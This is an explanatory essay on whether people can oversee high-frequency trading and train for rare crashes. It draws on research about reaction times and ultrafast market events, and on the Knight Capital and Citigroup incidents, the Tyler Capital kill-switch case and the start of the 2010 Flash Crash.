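# Can people oversee high-frequency trading, and can they be trained for rare market crashes?

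## What does overseeing high-frequency trading ask of a person?

High-frequency trading is automated trading that places and cancels very many orders very quickly and usually holds what it buys only briefly, often for a fraction of a second. Computers decide on each purchase and sale. People choose the strategy and watch the system run, and their firms and regulators count on them to step in when it fails. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, put high-frequency trading at over a third of share trading in the United Kingdom and perhaps 60% or more in the United States. People disagree about whether a person can usefully oversee anything that fast.

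### A small trade

Electronic exchanges use an order book, a live list of offers to buy and sell, with prices and quantities. Suppose the highest offer to buy a certain share is €4.50, the lowest offer to sell is €4.80, and prices on this exchange move in steps of 10 cents. A trading firm's algorithm adds two orders, one to buy 100 shares at €4.60 and one to sell 100 at €4.70. A pension fund sells the firm 100 shares at €4.60, and a moment later another investor buys them at €4.70. The firm has earned 10 cents a share, or €10, and is left with no shares.

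A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell in this way and profits from the difference between the two prices. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes this as the usual role of high-frequency algorithms. Market making helps other investors too. The pension fund and the other investor both got a better price than the order book had offered them before, and neither had to wait for the other to arrive. The market also became more liquid, meaning that people could buy or sell more quickly without moving the price much.

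The firm can lose money if the share's value changes while its orders are still in the book. If bad news cuts the value to €4.30, the firm has to cancel its standing offer to buy at €4.60 before a rival sells to it at that price. It therefore needs low latency, meaning a short delay between an event in the market and its system's response. To reduce latency, firms put their servers as close to the exchange as they can. They also keep their strategies fairly simple, as Baxter and Cartlidge point out, because long calculations take time.

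### From making trades to minding them

London's traders dealt face to face until 27 October 1986, when the "Big Bang" deregulation moved the London Stock Exchange onto screens. Algorithms later took over the trading itself. An investor who wanted a large block of shares used to hire a floor broker, who bought it in small pieces and used his judgment to avoid driving up the price. According to *How Complexity and Uncertainty Grew with Algorithmic Trading*, execution algorithms now do this work, and people set the time frame and other limits. Some of these algorithms spread a purchase over days or even months, so automated trading is not always fast.

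Baxter and Cartlidge find two kinds of work left for the trader. One is to configure the algorithms, monitor their trades and evaluate the results. The other is to diagnose faults and work out how to fix them under pressure, because rival systems will try to make money from a faulty one.

Practitioners describe the job in much the same way. *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra, 2012) reports interviews with fourteen senior people in the business, conducted for the UK government. One called his firm's traders "anti-traders", whose job is to wind down the firm's position when the market behaves abnormally or a component fails, until somebody understands what is going on. Another said that traders adjust the settings, such as how much weight the algorithm gives each input when it calculates a price. Some of the intervention is also automated. A third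 interviewee described a model that sells what it holds when a price moves two or three percent for reasons the model cannot explain, because its confidence in its forecasts drops. The fourteen were among more than sixty executives the researchers approached. Their accounts show how firms conceive of the job but are weaker evidence of how well anyone does it.

Engineers call this kind of job supervisory control. A person sets up and monitors an automatic system and steps in when needed. Writers on artificial intelligence now use "human oversight" for much the same thing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) defines oversight of a running system as monitoring it for failures and intervening by overriding a decision, changing an input or handing the problem to someone else.

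### Situation awareness at a trading desk

Stepping in only helps if the person knows what is happening. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this "situation awareness". Mica Endsley formally defined the term in a 1995 paper. *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, lists its three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and predicting what is likely to happen next.

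In the market maker example, the algorithm should never hold more than a few hundred shares, but the screen shows 40,000 and rising. Perception means seeing that number and recognizing that it is odd. Comprehension means knowing why. A broken connection may be blocking the algorithm's sell orders, or the orders may be fine and the whole market is selling. Projection means foreseeing what follows from each course of action, including how large the position will be in another minute if the algorithm keeps running, and what the firm stands to lose if someone stops it now and leaves the firm with 40,000 shares in a falling market. A trader may spot the position at once and still not know which explanation is right, and the best response depends on that.

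Beunza and colleagues interviewed a man who learned of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 when he heard a couple of traders shout "What is going on?" US share prices plunged that day and mostly recovered within minutes. With no news to explain such a drop, he said, he would normally blame a "fat finger", a trader's typing error, and assume that prices would bounce back. He would have been right about the rebound that day, but a typing error probably didn't cause the crash.

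Lapses in awareness are common on trading floors. Leaver and Reader (2016), in *Human factors in financial trading*, sorted 750 incidents at an energy trading firm by cause and found problems with situation awareness in 51% of them. Their scheme divides awareness into attention, gathering information, interpretation and anticipation, which closely matches Endsley's levels (the first two both belong to perception). The companion study, *Near misses in financial trading*, examined 1,000 harmless errors and found that situation awareness helped prevent harm in 46% of them and teamwork in 65%. A typical slip in this research is typing an extra zero into a price. The figures show that awareness matters when people make the trades themselves, but they are weaker evidence about people who watch an algorithm trade.

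### The argument against relying on people

One argument holds that it is a mistake to expect such awareness from anyone in the cases that matter most. It goes like this:

1. Speed: trading systems act so fast that no one can perceive, understand and anticipate what they are doing in time to help.
2. Rarity: serious crashes come so seldom that people cannot learn from experience how to handle them.
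3. Doubtful trainability: research on expertise gives reason to doubt that training can supply the skill that experience does not.
4. Conclusion: we should not expect people to step in and rescue automated trading when it fails.

Rarity and training hardly matter when a failure is too fast for anyone to act, because even a perfectly trained trader would be too late. When there is time to act, rarity alone is not enough to support the conclusion, since a trader who has never lived through a crash might still have practised for one. The conclusion also applies only to rescue in the moment, not to the work people do beforehand, such as testing the software and setting its limits.

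Much of this predates high-frequency trading. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers who distrust people automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. But the machine is there because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. A person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and even that is doubtful if the computer was brought in because human judgment wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. She said the plant should not be built if no one could provide that response and the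 consequences of failure were unacceptable.

She also pointed out that an operator who seldom intervenes loses the skill to do so. A firm cannot solve this by hiring someone unskilled to watch. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument that such a person would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

On training, however, Bainbridge disagrees with the argument. She knew that simulators cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she proposed teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses. Her "final irony" was that the systems that least often need a person may need the greatest investment in training. Baxter and Cartlidge repeat the point for trading and think the ironies can be overcome. All three, whose work supplies the speed and rarity premises, see rare intervention as a reason to train people more.

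Another reason to doubt that training can work appears in Macroresilience's *people make poor monitors for computers* (2011), a blog post about the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the financial crisis. It argues that people develop intuitive expertise only with clear feedback, which complex automated systems often don't provide. Its example from finance, though, is the models banks used to price complicated derivatives, which are quite different from high-frequency trading.

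Recent work is divided in much the same way. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) takes its premise about speed from a 2017 book by Aldridge and Krawciw, who argued that trading in microseconds had become too fast for periodic risk management and that risk should be monitored on the same time scale as the trading. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) warns that human analysts lose their skill through disuse and proposes compulsory "AI-off" exercises, modelled on the rules that make pilots fly by hand.

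### How far trading resembles flying

Baxter and Cartlidge apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to trading by comparing it with aviation. Airlines compete for the best slots, and trading firms compete for fleeting differences in price. Pilots monitor each aircraft much as traders monitor each algorithm, and regulators try to keep both industries safe without stopping them from making money. The jobs have also changed in similar ways. Pilots once learned to aviate, navigate and communicate; they now learn to aviate, communicate and manage systems, and they have become less skilled at recovering from a stall by hand. Traders who no longer place trades have probably lost skills too, and in an emergency they may need to do things they have rarely or never done.

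Trading differs from aviation mostly in ways that make it harder to oversee. Aircraft have to queue for a runway, but nothing comparable slows down trades. Air traffic controllers are independent of the airlines, whereas the people who watch trading algorithms have an interest in exploiting any anomaly they see. Aviation also adopts new equipment slowly. Engineers conceived one data link in 1975, and it became compulsory for visual flights in Europe only in 2005, whereas trading firms introduce new algorithms every few weeks. Some of aviation's remedies would not work in trading at all. Controllers stay alert by working short spells at their displays, but even a well-rested trader cannot follow individual trades when thousands fit inside one human reaction time.

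A firm can usually switch off an algorithm, which makes the trader's job easier than a pilot's in one respect. Bainbridge used an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that someone must stabilise because it cannot be shut down. Stopping an algorithm may leave the firm with shares it does not want, perhaps at a heavy loss, but pressing a button takes far less skill than recovering from a stall. The trader therefore needs less skill than the analogy with pilots suggests, at least when stopping is the right response.

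### Three different jobs

"Overseeing trading" covers at least three jobs, and the right response depends on what has gone wrong. Baxter and Cartlidge drew part of this distinction. They thought a firm could let a machine shut down a single faulty system, but that people at the firms, the exchanges and the regulator should be involved in a decision to close an exchange or a whole market.

The narrowest job is catching a fault in one's own system. The evidence is mostly inside the firm, in its positions, order counts, and profits and losses. The remedy is often a kill switch, a control that cancels the firm's open orders and stops its algorithms from trading. The relevant time for the speed premise is how long a fault takes to ruin the firm, which may be much longer than a single trade takes. Rarity is also less of a problem, at least for minor faults. An interviewee in the study by Beunza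 and colleagues described outages as "part of the operational cycle".

Sudden market-wide falls are a different problem, and they have become faster: by Baxter and Cartlidge's figures, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost 35% in three weeks in 1929 and 22% in one day in 1987, while in 2010 it dropped 9% and largely recovered within 20 minutes. A trader who checks the firm's own algorithm during such a fall may find nothing wrong with it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* points out that automated systems can each behave as designed while their combined effect destabilises the market. According to *A new sociology of humans and machines*, algorithms act more alike than human traders do because most of them react similarly to the same public information. It is also unclear what the trader should do, because pulling out protects the firm, but when many market makers pull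 out together, liquidity disappears and prices fall further. An exchange, unlike a single firm, can use a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses trading after a large price move. People who watch the whole market also need different information. *Algorithmic Monitoring* (2026) offers one possible source, an estimate of the probability of market stress that they can weigh alongside their own expertise.

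Recognising a building financial crisis has little to do with overseeing high-frequency trading. A crisis such as that of 2007–2012 is a breakdown of credit and banking that unfolds over months or years, so people don't miss it because they react too slowly. The difficulty is that such crises are rare, and the remaining question is whether training can make up for that. The warning signs lie in loans and in how banks fund themselves, where someone watching an order book has no particular reason to look. Skill at stopping runaway algorithms would not have made a trader especially likely to foresee the mortgage losses. Using 2007–2012 as the example of a crash in an argument about microsecond trading therefore changes the subject.

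## How far beyond human speed does trading run?

A person takes about 150 to 200 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to respond to a simple signal such as a light or a sound. Baxter and Cartlidge compare this with the fastest trades of 2013, which took around 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Between 15,000 and 20,000 such trades could happen one after another in the time a person takes to react.

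Even that is generous to the trader, because pressing a button when a light comes on takes no thought. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) gives two slower figures that are closer to what a trader does. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that she is in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least about one second to notice a cue and physically act on it.

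### Races between algorithms

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how small a head start decides who gets a trade. They obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. Ordinary market data leave out the messages that failed, so they don't show who lost a race or that a race took place.

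A typical race resembles the example in the previous section, where bad news made a market maker's standing offer to buy at €4.60 too generous. The market maker's algorithm tries to cancel the offer while rivals' algorithms try to sell to it at that price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so a tiny lead is enough to win. The winner's lead over the first loser was most often 5 to 10 microseconds, with a median of 46 microseconds and a mean of 79. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because small random delays inside the exchange's computers let another one overtake it.

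These are gaps between two messages, not the time a trade takes, so they cannot show whether trades themselves became faster after 2013. They do show how quickly a trader must react to compete. A human reaction time of 200 milliseconds is more than 4,000 times the median gap.

Races are also common. A share in the FTSE 100, an index of the hundred largest British companies, had about 537 a day, or roughly one a minute. These races accounted for about a fifth of the share's trading but lasted only 0.043 seconds a day in total, less time than a person needs to react to a flash of light. The average race was worth only about £2, and six firms won more than 80% of races.

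Aquilina and colleagues wrote that firms had measured the race in milliseconds a decade earlier and now measured it in microseconds or even nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The added speed hardly matters for human oversight, because people are already thousands of times too slow to compete. The more important question for someone overseeing the system is whether trading can also go badly wrong at this speed.

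### Crashes shorter than a second and a half

Johnson and colleagues searched the prices of many shares on several exchanges between 2006 and 2011 for large, very brief moves. They counted a move if the price changed at least ten times in one direction without reversing, by more than 0.8% in total, within less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 crashes and upward spikes, which researchers now call ultrafast extreme events. They show one crash and one spike in detail, each lasting 25 milliseconds.

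These events were first called "black swans", a popular name for rare shocks, but the name fits poorly because they happen so often. Cartlidge and Cliff (2018), in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, put the average at more than ten a day. The fastest failures are therefore not the rare ones, so an argument that relies on both speed and rarity needs an event that is both fast and rare.

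Johnson and colleagues also made the bolder claim that people drop out and the market becomes all-machine at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. The sizes of events longer than a second fitted a power law, a pattern in which doubling the size of a move always makes it rarer by the same factor. When they included progressively shorter events, the fit broke down at around those two thresholds. They suggested that crashes have the lower threshold because most traders own shares and react to a fall as fast as they physically can, whereas a sudden rise seems less urgent.

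They backed the claim with a mathematical model. Each trader in it, human or machine, looks at whether each of the last $m$ price moves was up or down, then follows whichever of its strategies has worked best lately. The market has $2^{m+1}$ different strategies. If traders look back three moves, there are 16 strategies, so 100 traders average about six to a strategy, and whole groups end up buying or selling at the same moment without intending to. If they look back ten moves, there are 2,048 strategies, and such crowding is unusual.

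Typical price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders in the crowded market, but roughly with the square root of that number in the uncrowded one, where four times as many traders make the swings about twice as large. Algorithms that must act within milliseconds have to be simple and use little information about the past, so Johnson and colleagues identified them with the crowded market.

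The model shows how simple, fast algorithms could produce sudden jumps, but it cannot show that they did, because the price records do not identify who was trading. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that distinguishing the possible explanations may require data on traders' identities. The match with human reaction times is also weaker evidence than it looks. A simple reaction takes up to 200 milliseconds, a grandmaster's recognition 650 and an ordinary decision about 1,000, so a break almost anywhere in that range would have been close to some human limit.

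The ten shares with the most ultrafast events all belonged to financial institutions. The 2012 paper compared these events to the tiny cracks that appear in an aircraft's fuselage before a piece breaks off. The revised version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), suggested that cascades of these events may have helped to cause the wider instability that followed in the financial crisis.

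Part of the pattern may come from how ultrafast events are defined. US share prices normally move in steps of at least one cent, so ten steps add up to at least 10 cents, which is more than 0.8% of any share price below $12.50. When bank shares collapsed in 2008, a run of ten small steps could qualify even if it would have been too small before. Nervous traders may also have left fewer orders in the book for bank shares than for others. Either effect would make ultrafast events more common during a crisis even if the events did not help cause it.

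### Fast traders or thin order books?

In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) looked for the same kind of event in samples of 100 heavily traded US shares from 2014 and 2021. They counted 526 events in 2014, about five per share, and 1,461 in 2021. These counts are poor evidence of a trend, partly because the two samples had only 81 shares in common. In addition, 444 of the 2021 events happened in one share, American Airlines, on 28 January. Markets were then in a short squeeze, in which people who have bet on a fall must buy shares back as the price rises, which pushes it up further. Excluding those 444 events leaves 1,017 for 2021.

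Their main explanation is thin liquidity. Suppose the highest offers to buy a stock are for 100 shares at $50.00 and another 100 at $49.50, because traders have just cancelled the orders in between. A sale of just 150 shares then drives the price down by 1%. Henrichs and colleagues found that a single jump like this often made up most of an ultrafast event, and that larger jumps tended to go with smaller amounts traded. The gap between the best prices to buy and to sell had usually begun to widen before the event. Most events came just after regular trading opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, when the order book is filling up or emptying.

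On this account, it doesn't matter whether a person or an algorithm is trading, because either can cancel an order and either can send the order that falls into the gap. The patterns were broadly similar in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, although high-frequency traders' share of US trading changed considerably over those years. Henrichs and colleagues add that the events were short, isolated and most common when trading was quiet, which does not look like a chain reaction among algorithms.

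*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) lists market manipulation, typing errors and intermarket sweep orders as other possible causes. A sweep order lets a trader buy or sell immediately on one exchange, without waiting for that exchange to check for better prices elsewhere, so a large one can use up the orders in a thin order book. Henrichs and colleagues cite work by Golub, Keane and Poon on this order type and on the splitting of trade among many exchanges. That work also found that mini flash crashes made shares less liquid. Human orders may matter too. Henrichs and colleagues report an estimate that single "large" orders set off 60% of the events in 2007–2008, though "large" refers to the effect on the price, not the number of shares.

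Cartlidge and Cliff argued that news could hardly explain a price that drops and recovers at once, since that would take two opposite stories in quick succession. They concluded that the cause must be how traders, mostly algorithms at that speed, react to one another. But Henrichs and colleagues found that only a few prices bounced back immediately. Most stayed near the extreme they had reached, at least at first, so the argument applies to a minority of the events.

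Fast traders may still be partly to blame when liquidity is thin, because high-frequency firms supply many of the orders in the order book and may have just withdrawn them. The records that Henrichs and colleagues used show the best prices and the trades, but not who cancelled which orders.

The evidence is mixed on whether fast firms supply liquidity when it is needed. In the London races, Aquilina and colleagues found that the six most successful firms accounted for about 80% of the trading against other people's standing orders, but had placed only about 42% of the orders that were taken. Four of the six took five times as much liquidity as they provided. These races, though, took place in ordinary conditions. Baxter and Cartlidge summarise Foresight, a two-year British government review that credited computer trading with better liquidity and lower costs overall and found no direct evidence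 that it had made prices more volatile. The review also noted that fast market makers tend to leave in periods of uncertainty, when other investors need them most. Good average liquidity should therefore give little reassurance to someone watching for a crash.

### People and robots in a laboratory market

Cartlidge and Cliff, in *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, looked for signs of an all-machine market under controlled conditions. Each of their markets had six students and six trading robots, with three buyers and three sellers in each group. During a ten-minute session, every trader received a stream of instructions to buy or sell within a price limit. Each student's instructions were also given to a robot in the same role at the same time, so both groups had the same opportunities. The students earned a fixed fee, and the most profitable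 could win an iPad. The researchers mainly varied how long the robots paused between actions, from a tenth of a second to ten seconds.

If speed made no difference, about half of all trades would be between a student and a robot. The share was 52.5% with the ten-second robots, 46.5% with the five-second robots and 45.8% with the one-second robots. The last two did not differ significantly from half. With the robots that acted every 100 milliseconds, the share was 41.5%, which was significantly below half. The fastest robots traded with each other more than chance would predict, and so did the students.

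This supports Johnson and colleagues only in part. The decline was gradual, with no break at a human reaction time, and four in ten trades were still between a person and a machine when the robots were fastest. The sleep times are also a rough measure of speed, because a robot woke early whenever a new instruction or trade arrived. Cartlidge and Cliff called their evidence tentative. It came from 23 sessions in which no ultrafast crash could have occurred, because each participant could only buy or only sell and the researchers tightly controlled the flow of orders.

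A bug in the experiments is at least as relevant to oversight as their results. Cartlidge and Cliff (2012), in *Exploring the “robot phase transition” in experimental human-algorithmic markets*, recount that their first results made little sense to them. When they looked for the reason, they found a bug in the trading robots' code, which had already affected two papers they had written with colleagues. Baxter and Cartlidge add that the bug made the robots trade at prices far from the level at which supply and demand balanced, and that nobody spotted it while the markets were running.

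Those markets were small and simple, and they ran for minutes, so slow reflexes cannot be why everyone missed the fault. The students were there to make money and nobody had asked them to look for faulty robots, so this was not a fair test of monitoring. Still, the episode shows that people can miss a problem even when they have time to notice it.

### Fast trades, slow failures

The speed premise is right insofar as nobody can intervene in a crash that lasts 25 milliseconds, whether it was caused by algorithms or by a careless order in an empty order book. Any protection has to be in place beforehand or work automatically. Johnson and colleagues drew the same conclusion, and proposed preventing such events by adding algorithms whose strategies differ from the popular ones.

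But a market failure can unfold much more slowly than the trades within it. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, puts the fastest human intervention at about one second and the length of the 2010 Flash Crash at about 1,000 seconds. Although trades took microseconds that day, a person still had time to act before the crash ended.

Suppose the market maker's algorithm from the previous section develops a fault and buys 1,000 unwanted shares a second. Whether each purchase takes ten microseconds or ten milliseconds makes no difference to the firm. If someone stops the algorithm after five seconds, the firm is left with 5,000 shares. If the trader first spends two minutes working out whether the fault is in the algorithm or the market, the firm is left with 120,000. The damage depends on how fast the position grows and how long people take to notice, decide and act. A reaction time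 measured with a flashing light covers only a small part of that time.

Noticing a failure may take the longest. Baxter and Cartlidge point out that traders cannot follow individual trades, so they see a failure only once its effects are large enough to show up in the totals on their screens. Even so, people have time to react to a failure that lasts for minutes. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, took 45 minutes to stop its faulty software in August 2012, long enough for 13,500 reactions of 200 milliseconds each. Slow reflexes therefore don't explain why its staff didn't stop the losses sooner.

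## What did people notice and do when automated trading went wrong?

Senior staff at Knight Capital saw trouble as soon as the market opened on 1 August 2012, but they couldn't tell where it was coming from. The main record of that morning is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. Early guesses were that the firm had let test software trade on the live market, but the SEC traced the losses to code that Knight had stopped using years before.

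### Knight Capital: seen at once, understood too late

The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to determine when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

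Suppose a customer wanted 500 shares. Seven of the servers would buy 500 and stop. The eighth would keep buying past 500 because it did not record that the order was complete.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails gave Knight a chance to find the fault before it lost any money, but the firm hadn't designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

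When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position growing in an account that Knight used partly for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. They had the first level of situation awareness, perception, but not the second, comprehension. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions had come from. Their monitoring screen didn't display limits, so staff had to know that the account was supposed to hold no more than $2 million, and no alarm sounded when the position exceeded it. The screen also lagged in heavy trading and showed inaccurate figures.

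The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse because the reused setting then switched on Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have been safer than trying to repair it, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a system.

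By the time the orders stopped, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy. It lost more than $460 million.

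In a separate incident in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend drill after the market opened on Monday. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask more broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings

At Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022, an algorithm carried out a person's mistake. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on the main events.

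A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. One of the tools for building such an order was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the order directly into the bank's order system, but typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. This created an order to sell 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,684 each, or roughly $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

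The trader checked the size of the order, but only in a field that depended on an outside price feed. Several other fields showed the size correctly. The feed was down, so the system substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on.

At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the warnings that allowed it, and chose to override them. The warning about the size of the whole order was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, because the system couldn't calculate the total without the price feed. A second box then showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

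Automatic checks stopped more than half of the order before any selling began. Limits that no trader could override removed $248 billion, and other checks removed $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. The London desk had no absolute limit on the total value of an order, although the bank's New York desk had introduced one in 2013. The FCA found that such a limit would have cancelled the whole order.

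The algorithm started selling at 8:56:40. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about very large orders appeared on a monitoring screen. The team that normally watched the screen was on scheduled leave and had handed the job over at 8:48 to a desk that mainly handled clients' orders. People on that desk noticed European shares were falling. They called other desks, checked the news and answered clients' questions about the drop, but they didn't at first connect it with their own bank. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close.

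The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The bank's risk screen showed minus $800 million and was rapidly getting worse, when it should have shown a position equivalent to owning about $1.1 billion of shares. The trader went back to the order, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the bank lost $48 million.

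A separate team, whose job included watching for disorderly markets, e-mailed the monitoring desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that this team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The remaining eight were too few to show the team how big the problem was, whereas the trader had received so many warnings that they were easy to skip. The problem was finally caught by someone who saw a single number on a screen and knew roughly what it should be.

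An earlier incident at the same bank shows that a prompt response to an alert can also do harm. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move them from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the alert about the rejected purchase, split the order in two and resubmitted the first part in time. They didn't see the alert about the rejected sale until after the closing auction. The bank bought 2 million shares and sold none, which pushed up the price. It lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The monitoring software didn't show that the two orders belonged together, and it didn't rank alerts by size.

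### Tyler Capital: a careful firm takes half an hour

Knight and Citigroup both lacked safeguards that their regulators expected, so their delays may be poor evidence of how quickly a well-run firm can respond. Tyler Capital, a London high-frequency trading firm with about 50 staff, is a better test. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes how the firm responded when it lost its monitoring in February 2017.

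Min and Borch's research team did 189 interviews at 141 trading firms, banks, exchanges and other institutions between 2017 and 2020. At Tyler Capital, they interviewed 18 people, some more than once, and visited three times for a couple of days each. They also read 324 pages of internal documents, including incident reports. The firm let them use its name, which is unusual in such a secretive business. Min and Borch acknowledge that the firm had an interest in looking reliable, and they checked what people told them against the documents and their own observations. They concluded that Tyler Capital had probably done more than most of its rivals to guard against accidents.

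Tyler Capital tried to work as a "high-reliability organisation". The idea comes from studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighting crews, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. Researchers credit this record to five habits: looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations, paying close attention to daily operations, preparing to recover from trouble, and letting the people who know most take charge in an emergency. Such an organisation tries to catch small failures like Knight's 97 unread e-mails.

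Tyler Capital's algorithms ran on a server beside the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers in Illinois, and its staff monitored them from London over a high-speed transatlantic network. The network's operator had placed its two undersea cables far apart so that one could take over if the other failed, but a ship dragging its anchor cut both. The algorithms kept trading as usual, but the staff could no longer watch the orders closely.

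Staff learned of the lost connection from an automatic alert, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had prepared in advance. He and the firm's engineers contacted the network company and the exchange, looked into the cause and began using a monitoring tool provided by the exchange. The tool was slightly slower than the lost connection, and he decided it wasn't good enough. He activated the kill switch almost 30 minutes after the firm learned of the problem.

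Min and Borch point out that half an hour is slow compared with trading algorithms and not much less than the 45 minutes in which Knight collapsed. But nothing was wrong with Tyler Capital's trades, and Min and Borch think most firms would have reacted much faster to a critical fault. The half hour therefore shows how long a careful firm deliberated when it wasn't losing money, not how fast its staff could stop a runaway algorithm. Many firms would not have stopped at all. Firms routinely use a kill switch when losses mount, but Tyler Capital used its kill switch because it could no longer monitor its algorithms properly.

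In autumn 2018, the firm also rehearsed for a worse failure. It hired an American law firm to run an exercise in which several failures led its algorithms to build up huge positions and set off a market panic while its monitoring was defective. The lawyers then asked the questions a regulator would ask. According to a senior software engineer, the trading firm had to let the system do things it normally couldn't to make the scenario possible. The lawyers judged the firm's protections to be extremely strong, but it still tightened some monitoring procedures afterwards.

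### What each minute cost

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. If someone had taken 30 seconds to notice the growing position, 30 seconds to decide that no legitimate trade could explain it, and 5 seconds to disconnect the router, Knight would have lost about $11 million at that average rate. A simple reaction time of 200 milliseconds would account for only about $34,000 of that.

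Knight's losses probably didn't grow at a constant rate, because the staff made the fault worse partway through and the final figure also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. But even if Knight had lost money three times as fast as average during those first 65 seconds, stopping then would have avoided more than 90% of the loss.

The delays came at different stages in the three firms:

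| Firm | Noticing a problem | Understanding it | Deciding and stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Almost immediate at the open, after 89 minutes of unread e-mails | Probably most of the delay | No rule on when to disconnect | About 45 minutes |
| Citigroup | 10 minutes 20 seconds | Part of the last 3 minutes 30 seconds | The rest, including several attempts to cancel | 13 minutes 50 seconds |
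| Tyler Capital | Almost immediate, through an automatic alert | Part of the half hour | Part of the half hour, including a trial of the slower tool | Almost 30 minutes |

The entries for Knight are partly inferred, because the SEC did not publish times for the staff's actions during the 45 minutes. The delay in understanding the fault mattered largely because nobody had clear instructions to stop the router before they understood it. Knight could have told its staff to disconnect any system that pushed an account to ten times its limit. They would then have needed only to notice that an account with a $2 million limit had reached $20 million, and could have looked for the old code after the router was off.

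At Citigroup, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the mistake. The trader could cancel the order without asking anyone and did so within three and a half minutes of seeing the wrong figure. The bank also lost less than it might have because its algorithm was slow by design and automatic controls suspended many of the orders. In almost 14 minutes, the algorithm sold less than 1% of the shares it was instructed to sell.

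### The Flash Crash: what traders could see

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 hit the whole market rather than a single firm. The CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and share trading, jointly published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), almost five months later.

Prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) names the seller as Waddell & Reed. The company's algorithm was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price or speed.

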